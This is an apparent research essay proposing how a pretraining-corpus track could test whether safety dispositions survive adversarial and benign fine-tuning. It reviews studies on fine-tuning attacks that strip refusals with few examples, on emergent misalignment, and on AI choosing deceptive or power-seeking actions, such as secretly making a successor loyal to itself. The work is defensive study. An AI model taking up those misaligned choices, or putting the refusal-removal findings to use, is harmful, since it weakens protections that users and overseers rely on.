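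How fine-tuning generalizes may matter more. Deeb and Roger built their tests from facts that don't help a model infer one another, so an attacker who teaches a model one of them still has to teach it the rest. Dispositions, however, carry over from one case to the next. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on only ten harmful examples, and it then answered many other harmful requests. An attack on a disposition may therefore need only enough examples to establish a pattern.

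This also makes it harder to tell recovery from new learning. A model that complies with requests the attack text doesn't cover may have already had a hidden tendency to comply, or it may have learned to comply during the attack.

Rathi and Radford suspect the opposite, that their results on medical knowledge extend to filtering for character traits and for stories about misaligned AI, but they didn't test this.

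### The test in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). One model's pretraining data was filtered for toxic and harmful text, and the other model was the baseline. Both were already instruction-tuned.

The team fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, making five passes in batches of 16 for a total of 1,218 steps. They then gave each model 250 other requests and had GPT-4o grade the responses. They also tried few-shot prompting, which puts examples of compliance in the prompt without changing the weights.

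On average, the filtered model and its variants with added safeguards were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the baseline and its variants. They were much more vulnerable to few-shot prompting. Circuit breaking worked well on these models, but training them to give incompetent answers to harmful requests had little effect.

These results are weak evidence for the hypothesis. With 250 requests, the standard error of one model's average score could be as much as 3.2 percentage points, so a slight advantage could be chance. The grader scored responses on both attempted compliance and correctness, because some of the defended models had learned to comply incompetently. A low score could therefore mean that a model refused or that it attempted an answer and got it wrong.

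Both models had the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. The attack may mainly have undone that training, and this could hide a difference between the corpora. O'Brien and colleagues also caution against assuming that results from such small models apply to large, state-of-the-art ones.

The contrast with biology is also hard to interpret because the biology experiments used models four times as large, with no separate instruction tuning, and ran the attacks for about eight times as many steps. A fixed recipe would allow a cleaner comparison. The organizers could train one model on the original corpus, one on a version without dangerous biology and one on a version without toxic text, then put all three through the same instruction tuning. They would attack the biology-filtered model with biology papers and the toxicity-filtered model with toxic text, and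 compare each with the baseline under the same attack.

### Training only on safe text

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models on different selections of it. They gave all the models the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

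After the mathematics training, the model pretrained on unfiltered text had an attack success rate of 38.8%. The model pretrained only on text with a score of 0 did worse, at 43.8%. Maini and colleagues then added other material to the safe text, one kind at a time. Harmful passages rewritten with explanations of the danger lowered the rate to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about ethics lowered it to 20.0%.

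Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise from filtering is modest evidence for this, since two pretraining runs can differ by several points by chance. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much larger, but it came from adding text that explains or demonstrates good behaviour. It is strong evidence for adding such text, but weaker evidence for leaving the original harmful text in. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that filtering out discussion of AI added little once the corpus contained extra positive examples.

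The full system had an attack success rate of 8.4%, but part of that improvement came from a search procedure used while the model was generating text. Maini and colleagues had inserted warning tags into harmful text, and the search discarded continuations likely to lead to a tag. In a corpus track, a submission could include the tags, but the organizers would have to ban the search or use it on every model.

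*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, supports the finding about safe text. The researchers trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. With ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe base model, and the models that got the rewritten text and refusals after 20% or 60% were the safest. All five researchers had worked on *Safety Pretraining* and reused its datasets, so this isn't an independent replication.

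A later start also meant less of the new material, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount. But if timing matters, the track's rules would need to specify whether entrants can choose the order of their text. A recipe that shuffled every corpus would remove any benefit from a good order.

### Adding toxic text to make correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and added toxic text without commentary. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a cleaned web corpus and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training two models with different seeds for each share.

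The added posts made the base models more toxic, but up to a share of about 10%, they also made the toxicity easier to reduce. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from the Toxigen test.

| Correction | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
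| Direct preference optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Weak steering worked much better on the model trained with toxic text, and the two steered models had almost the same loss on ordinary web text, 2.65 for that model and 2.63 for the one trained on the clean corpus. With strong steering, the model trained with toxic text was again less toxic, but its loss rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean one, so some of that advantage came with a decline in general ability.

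Li and colleagues explain the effect by the way a network stores concepts. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to place some of them along overlapping directions. They measure the overlap for concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. When *E* is close to 1, changing one concept also changes another. In a toy network, giving a rare concept more training data reduced its overlap with the others. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the activations recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the corpus included 25% 4chan posts. If toxicity has a clearer direction of its own, a developer can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

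These results support the claim that exposure can help, but they concern how well a developer can correct a model, and a later attack might undo the correction. An attacker might even exploit a clear direction by pushing the activations the other way. The one adversarial test used prompts designed to break the model's safeguards. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 10% toxic text. On 200 prompts, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent.

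Given these results, a corpus with toxic text would score worse than a clean one if the organizers tested only base models, but it could score better if they tested both models after the same correction. The organizers would have to decide in advance whether the track judges base models or corrected ones.

### Training for beneficial traits

The most direct evidence that a disposition can persist under harmful fine-tuning comes from reinforcement learning, not pretraining data. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were highly rewarded in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used it at OpenAI to reward 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They generated conversations in 12 domains, including health, law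 and education, each with its own grading criteria.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement-learning data. A baseline trained with the same compute used only the ordinary data. The model trained for beneficial traits did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

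To test persistence, the team fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell on five evaluations. The first two measure medical answers, and the other three measure behaviour more broadly.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
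| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment Questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec Compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice. Beneficial-trait training reduced the drop in scores by an average of only 0.07 on the medical tests, compared with 0.26 on the broader tests. It therefore did little to stop the behaviour the attack taught, but much more to limit emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects.

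However, the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have made the behaviour more persistent. Their prompt attacks used a better comparison, a baseline with equal compute. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score by 0.251 and the beneficial-trait model's by 0.119.

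In another control, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on a representative set of evaluations. The benefit therefore depended on what they rewarded. This limits what the study implies for a corpus track, because ordinary pretraining has no such reward. A submitted corpus would have to demonstrate or explain the desired behaviour in its text.

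### Could an attack rank the corpora?

The argument against an adversarial track is that it would probably give almost all models the same score, whatever their pretraining corpora contained. Every model that Hossain and colleagues tested became compliant under their strongest attack. After the 10,000 fine-tuning steps used for biology, nearly all models would probably comply with nearly everything.

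But the models could still differ in how quickly they changed. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), the baseline method was ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. It produced harmful responses to 16.2% of test prompts after training on 1,000 examples, 38.7% with 1,500, 55.7% with 2,000 and 63.2% with 2,500. The experiment did not vary the pretraining corpus, but two models could be far apart at 1,000 examples and still end up close together.

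Some evidence suggests that the pretraining corpus also affects the result. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) applied the same tampering to six models from *Safety Pretraining*. Refusals held up best in models whose pretraining combined safety measures, while models trained on raw or safe-only text lost refusals.

To measure speed, the organizers could count the examples needed to reach a fixed rate of compliance, such as 30%:

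$$n_{30} = \min\{\,n : H(n) \ge 0.30\,\}$$

*H*(*n*) is the share of harmful requests the model complies with after fine-tuning on *n* examples. A fixed threshold for *H*(*n*) would work better here than the method of Glarou and Jaggi, who measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. The models of Maini and colleagues all had attack success rates near zero after safety instruction tuning, so a filtered model could match the unfiltered one before the attack began.

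Sampling error matters less where compliance rises steeply. In the figures above, the compliance rate would reach 30% at about 1,307 examples if it rose linearly between measurements. With 250 test requests, the standard error at 30% is 2.9 percentage points, which would move the count by about 64 examples, or 5%. Differences between attack seeds and pretraining runs would add to this uncertainty.

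The attacks would be short enough to repeat many times. At the maximum example length O'Brien and colleagues used for biology, 1,000 examples contain about 2 million tokens, so roughly 150 attacks of that size would use as many tokens as one of their biology attacks. The organizers could test each model after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, using several random seeds.

They would also need a common form of post-training, because a base model may continue the text of a harmful request instead of refusing or answering it. If that training taught the models to refuse, the attack would partly measure how quickly fine-tuning removes the refusals, as it may have done in the *Deep Ignorance* test. Instruction tuning without safety examples would show the effect of the corpus more clearly, but it would be less like the training of a released model. The organizers could run both versions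 on a few submissions to see whether the ranking changes.

A second score could measure how far bad behaviour spreads. The organizers would fine-tune every model on bad advice in one subject, then test it on other subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) suggests that pretraining data can affect this spread. In an artificial dataset, raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. No entrant would submit a corpus with so many misaligned examples, so realistic differences could have a much smaller effect.

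The result would also depend on how long the fine-tuning runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models could write insecure code after eight steps without being misaligned on unrelated questions, but they were misaligned after 40. If the organizers stopped as soon as a model had learned to give the bad advice, they could miss broader misalignment that would appear with more training.

An adversarial track that measured speed and spread would therefore have a reasonable chance of separating a corpus rich in examples of good behaviour from an ordinary one. It would be much less likely to separate two corpora that differed only in how strictly they had been filtered for toxic text. Even a large difference in speed might offer little security. If one model needed 40 harmful examples to reach the threshold and another needed 400, the second model's corpus would have instilled a much more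 durable disposition, but an attacker could probably collect 400 examples in an afternoon.

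## Benign fine-tuning as a test of dispositions

Most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to attack it. A school might train one on worked mathematics problems, or a company on its customers' emails. If this makes the model deceptive, or willing to help with crimes when it used to refuse, the developer's choice of pretraining data has done little for those users. In a benign test, the organizers would fine-tune every submission's model on such ordinary data and measure how much of the intended disposition remained.

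A benign fine-tuning test is easier to design than an adversarial one. An attacker keeps trying until something works, so the organizers of an adversarial track have to search for strong attacks. Ordinary users aren't trying to remove a model's honesty, so a benign track needs only a representative sample of the fine-tuning that users do. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to expose suppressed knowledge of biology, and ordinary data might expose a suppressed tendency in the same way.

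Results from Maini and colleagues suggest that benign fine-tuning can reveal differences between pretraining corpora. Their models complied with very different shares of harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, although a test just before this fine-tuning would have shown almost no difference.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied a broader set of dispositions than refusal. The web contains a lot of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on it may learn to predict such behaviour from an AI, and then behave that way when a prompt says it is an AI. The team uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on in this role.

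The team compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on unfiltered text. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI directly or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the team repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high, and the other's described AI systems that behave badly.

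To measure behaviour, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on writing about AI safety. Each offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 of the scenarios, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them.

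The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. After post-training, the plain prompt tells the model only that it is an AI assistant, and the prompt in the last column also says it is helpful, honest and harmless. The last row shows a variant that got its good examples in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of them synthetic.

| Corpus | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest and harmless" |
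|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Among base models, filtering lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, and good examples lowered it to 9%. The order was the same on the textbook questions (40%, 22% and 6%), so the models hadn't simply memorized answers from the synthetic documents. Bad examples didn't change the rate on the textbook questions.

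Every model then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two passes over 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, followed by direct preference optimization. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples throughout. This is the best evidence so far that a corpus can shape a disposition that lasts through later training.

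The evidence for filtering is weaker. Its lead over the baseline fell from 14 points to 6 under that prompt, and a 6-point lead is only about two standard errors. The standard error includes variation between prompt wordings but not between pretraining seeds. Tice and colleagues trained one model per corpus because each full run took about 20,000 processor hours.

The base model trained on the corpus with bad examples was the worst of the five, but after post-training it did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with toxic posts. The timing seems to matter, because two models given the bad examples only late in training ended at 42% and 43%, worse than the baseline's 34%.

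### Fine-tuning on 728 million ordinary tokens

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their post-trained models on 1.86 million benign conversations, a mixture of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The conversations totaled 728 million tokens, more than twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their biology filter. Tice and colleagues measured misalignment at several points during this training. Each model stayed at roughly the rate it had at the end of post-training, regardless of its pretraining corpus.

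This is encouraging for shaping dispositions with pretraining data, but the test was mild. The models had already trained on the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and again in post-training. Familiar text usually changes a model less than new text, because the model already predicts it well. The format also matched that of the misalignment questions. A company's emails or a hospital's notes would be less familiar, and the experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning on them would affect the models.

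The test was also less able to detect a reversal in some models than in others. If a model's rate is about the same before and after post-training, it will look stable even if fine-tuning undoes the post-training completely. This applies to the model with good examples throughout, whose rates in the table are between 9% and 12%. The model with bad examples is more informative because its rate had fallen by at least 24 points in post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't bring that rate back up.

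### The claim that models spring back

Tice and colleagues were testing a prediction by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. An elastic model resists change after pretraining, and the more deeply developers have aligned it, the faster it returns when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

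Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let *D*₁ be a large pretraining dataset, *D*₂ a much smaller alignment dataset and *D*₃ some new data. For each of the first two, γ measures how badly the model compresses it. As the amount of new data grows, both values of γ rise, and

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

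Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor. For Tice and colleagues' experiment, *k* would be about 140, because they used 550 billion tokens for pretraining and about 4 billion for supervised post-training. New data should therefore damage the model's fit to the post-training data roughly 140 times as fast as its fit to the corpus. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring joined to a soft one, where most of the stretch occurs in the soft spring.

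The theorem describes an idealized compressor trained on all three datasets together, while developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes that the new data are much smaller than the alignment data, but here they are about 18% of the size (728 million tokens against 4 billion). And it doesn't directly predict whether a model will lie. So although the benign result above is hard to reconcile with elasticity, it doesn't refute the theorem.

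The experiments behind the claim also used a different kind of fine-tuning. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the models with more aligned training did better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on negative data, meaning examples of the unwanted behaviour. Larger models also deteriorated faster at the start. A model could return to its earlier behaviour under that kind of training but not when a user fine-tunes it to write Python.

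If models did revert to their base-model behaviour, the effect on a submission would depend on its corpus. In the plain-prompt column, which is closest to the wording used for the base models, full reversion would raise the model with bad examples from 27% to 51%, and the baseline only from 41% to 45%. But it would lower the model with good examples at the end from 14% to 1%, because post-training had made that model worse. Reversion would thus harm entrants whose models had improved in post-training and help those whose models had got worse. It could also change the ranking, since the corpus with bad examples beats the baseline after post-training but not before.

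### How 100 harmless examples can undo refusals

Refusals can be much more fragile. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, further trained two chat models on about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers. Afterwards, neither model complied with any of the harmful requests in the test. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, the general exam, after five passes through 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples.

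| Model and method | Attack success, 100 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 59.6% | 47.2% | 67.6% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 11.0% | 65.3% | 31.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 67.5% | 68.7% | 57.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 2.5% | 73.8% | 16.7% | 70.5% |

Full-parameter fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples for 25 steps took Qwen2.5 from 0% to 67.5%. LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples raised it to only 2.5%. With full-parameter fine-tuning, results on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, were similar to those on Alpaca.

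Judging by the MMLU scores, some of these runs seem harsher than a sensible user would accept. Full-parameter training on 5,000 examples lowered Llama 3.1's score from 63.1% to near the 25% expected from guessing. General damage can't fully explain the loss of refusals, though, because Qwen2.5 lost most of its refusals after training on 100 examples while its MMLU score fell only five points. LoRA on 5,000 examples did not lower Llama 3.1's MMLU score, yet the model then complied with 31% of harmful requests.

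The refusals were also easy to restore. After the 100-example runs, training on ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%. Starting Llama 3.1's reply with a fixed apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests but that fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal. They traced this step to the last layers. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its lean towards refusing.

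This may explain why refusals collapsed while the dispositions measured by Tice and colleagues did not. The refusals came from a short stage at the end of training, while the good examples had been in the corpus from the start. But the two experiments also used different models, fine-tuning data and tests, so they can't establish that pretraining makes a disposition last longer. Testing that would require measuring both refusals and these dispositions in the same set of models.

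### Do the results depend on the dataset?

One objection to the test is that "benign" covers too many kinds of data for one result to mean much, and published results do differ. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) found that ordinary instruction data made a model noticeably more harmful in several of 11 categories. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, as a control run for another experiment. The model's average harmfulness barely changed, going from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5.

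Part of the disagreement probably comes from the training method. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, and Guo and colleagues also saw little harm from LoRA when they trained the standard version of the same model on 100 Alpaca examples. The model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training and 75.4% after training that changed all the weights.

The choice of examples within a dataset also matters. Guo and colleagues compared random samples of 100 Alpaca examples with samples chosen to conflict as little as possible with the model's safety training. For one version of Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 83.0% with the random sample and 54.2% with the low-conflict sample. A second method of choosing low-conflict examples gave a higher rate than the random sample in one of three cases.

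These are reasons to include more than one benign dataset in the track, not to drop the test. Fine-tuning on mathematics might leave intact a disposition that fine-tuning on general instructions would weaken, and the organizers can check this by running both. They should also draw more than one sample from each dataset, since a single lucky sample could make a corpus look more durable than it is.

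### When ordinary data contain bad advice

Some users train models on flawed data without knowing it. A collection of medical answers may include dangerous mistakes, and a code archive may be full of security holes. Training on such material can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also behaves badly on other subjects.

Alignment pretraining didn't prevent this. Tice and colleagues used LoRA adapters to fine-tune their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each dataset, and no pretraining corpus was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on good examples answered a question about ruling the world by recommending "absolute censorship". Its misalignment rate before fine-tuning was much lower than the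 baseline's, but this gave it no clear protection.

The amount of fine-tuning may have contributed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed emergent misalignment with both seeds. When misalignment appeared, it usually came late in training. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided it and still gave the model at least 90% of the coding skill it would have gained from the full run. In the other two, stopping early gave 75% and 87%.

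Tice and colleagues report emergent misalignment only for finished runs, so their corpora might have had different effects earlier in the runs. Advice in ordinary language could spread bad behaviour more readily than code does, which would explain why all four of their 6.9-billion-parameter models were affected but most of the larger models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested were not.

Pretraining did affect how much bad behaviour spread to other subjects in the artificial dataset of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. In the hardest task, changing the pretraining corpus raised the rate of bad behaviour on other subjects from 20% to 37% of the rate on the fine-tuned subject. But those corpora differed by far more than the 1% of synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues added.

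A benign track should therefore keep flawed data separate from ordinary data. A dataset of bad advice could be a useful extra test, but averaging its result with the results from mathematics and email datasets would make the score hard to interpret.

### Choosing between two answers

The two-choice questions are another weakness. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered base model's 45% doesn't show that it has settled bad intentions. It may have barely distinguished between the options. Guessing can't explain the 9% for good examples, though.

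Tice and colleagues checked that the questions were clear by giving them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that a capable model can tell which answer is misaligned, but not that a small model's choice of a letter predicts what it would do with access to a computer and a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simplistic.

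The effect also seems fairly narrow. On a personality test with four answers per question, post-training removed most of the differences between corpora. Stories about kind and steadfast AI companions helped much less than the synthetic documents, which described situations close to those in the questions. The textbook questions were new to the models, but the same language model had written them in the same format as the other questions. An entrant who knew the format could score well by adding thousands of documents about AI systems facing similar dilemmas.

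Schreiber and Goldstein used sentence completion instead. One of their 240 prompts begins, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model completed it by ending the friendship after fine-tuning on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after fine-tuning on insecure code. Both base models and chat models can complete sentences, so the organizers could use the same prompts at every stage. The drawback is that the answers need scoring, and the language model Schreiber and Goldstein used for this agreed only moderately with a second one.

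A track could use both formats, along with ordinary conversations in which a model could flatter or mislead the user. If a model trained on an entrant's corpus did well only on two-choice questions, the entrant would have less reason to claim that the model has a lasting disposition.

### What post-training can hide

The third objection is that developers don't release base models as assistants, and post-training may outweigh the corpus's effect. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, post-training reduced the benefit of filtering and reversed the ranking of two corpora. They also tested OLMo 2 7B, a finished model from another group. When the prompt asked for good behaviour, it chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time, slightly less often than their own best model with unfiltered pretraining. Good post-training may be able to reach the same score without any special documents in the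 corpus.

Testing at only one stage would miss such changes. With ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues found that adding the rewritten text and refusals partway through pretraining worked best for both base and instruction-tuned models. But after one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics, the best results came from adding them at the start or after 20% of pretraining. A corpus that introduced this material after 60% could therefore score well as a base model and after instruction tuning, but do worse than others after the mathematics fine-tuning.

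Testing models before and after post-training shows at which stage a difference between them arises. If base models trained on two corpora differ but are equal after post-training, then post-training has either hidden or removed the difference, and benign fine-tuning may show which. If the difference returns after benign fine-tuning, it was only hidden. If it doesn't return, developers who plan to use that post-training have little reason to prefer either corpus.

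Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning in post-training. Their safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, whereas their test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. More targeted training might have erased the corpus's advantage. Organizers can't settle this with one shared recipe, so they should describe the result as persistence under that recipe.

### A protocol for measuring persistence

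The organizers could run the benign test as follows:

1. **Write new questions.** After submissions close, a separate group writes questions from sources that entrants haven't seen, in several formats. Entrants know only which disposition the track measures.
2. **Test the base models.** The organizers test every submission's model and the unfiltered baseline.
3. **Apply shared post-training.** Every model gets the same data in the same order, and the organizers repeat the test.
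4. **Fine-tune on ordinary data.** They train separate copies on school mathematics, general instructions, programming, summaries of conversations and business correspondence. Each dataset gets one set of full-parameter runs and one set of LoRA runs.
5. **Test at fixed checkpoints.** They test after 25, 100, 400 and 1,250 steps, and measure general capability and skill at the new task at the same points.

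With batches of 20, the first and last checkpoints match the amounts of training in Guo and colleagues' runs on 100 and 5,000 examples. An early checkpoint is essential because refusals can collapse within 25 steps. Later checkpoints would detect slower erosion, such as the gradual rise with LoRA.

The organizers should choose the learning rates by trying them on the baseline. A setting is realistic if the model learns the task without losing much general capability. They should then use the same settings for every submission and flag any model that fails to learn the task, because training that had no effect doesn't test whether a disposition survives fine-tuning.

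The baseline has to go through the same fine-tuning, since even harmless data can change every model. Schreiber and Goldstein handled this by comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. For a corpus track, let *M* be the rate of misaligned answers after *t* steps on dataset *d*. The submission's lead is

$$A(t,d) = M_{\text{baseline}}(t,d) - M_{\text{submission}}(t,d)$$

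Scoring a submission by its lead over the baseline is fairer than scoring how much each model changes. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment tended to lose more alignment when they trained on insecure code. If a submission's misalignment rate rose from 9% to 15% while the baseline's stayed at 34%, the submission would look worse on change alone, though it would still be much better aligned.

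An average over datasets can hide a failure on one of them. In an invented example, the baseline and a submission start with misalignment rates of 34% and 9%. After training on the mathematics data, the rates are 40% and 20%, so the submission leads by 20 points. After training on the business correspondence, they are 36% and 34%, and the lead is 2 points. The average lead of 11 points would mislead a company that planned to train the model on correspondence, so the organizers should publish the lead on every dataset, along with the misalignment rates.

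The fine-tuning would take little compute compared with pretraining. With five datasets, two methods and two samples of each dataset, every model needs 20 runs. At 2,048 tokens per example, the most that O'Brien and colleagues allowed, the runs would use about 1 billion tokens in total, or 0.2% of the 550 billion in a pretraining run like those of Tice and colleagues.

A pilot wouldn't need any pretraining, because Tice and colleagues have released their models. A researcher could fine-tune the post-trained versions on unfamiliar data, such as the business correspondence, and see whether the gap between 34% and 9% remains. The model with bad examples would deserve the most attention, since its behaviour would worsen the most if it drifted back towards that of its base model.
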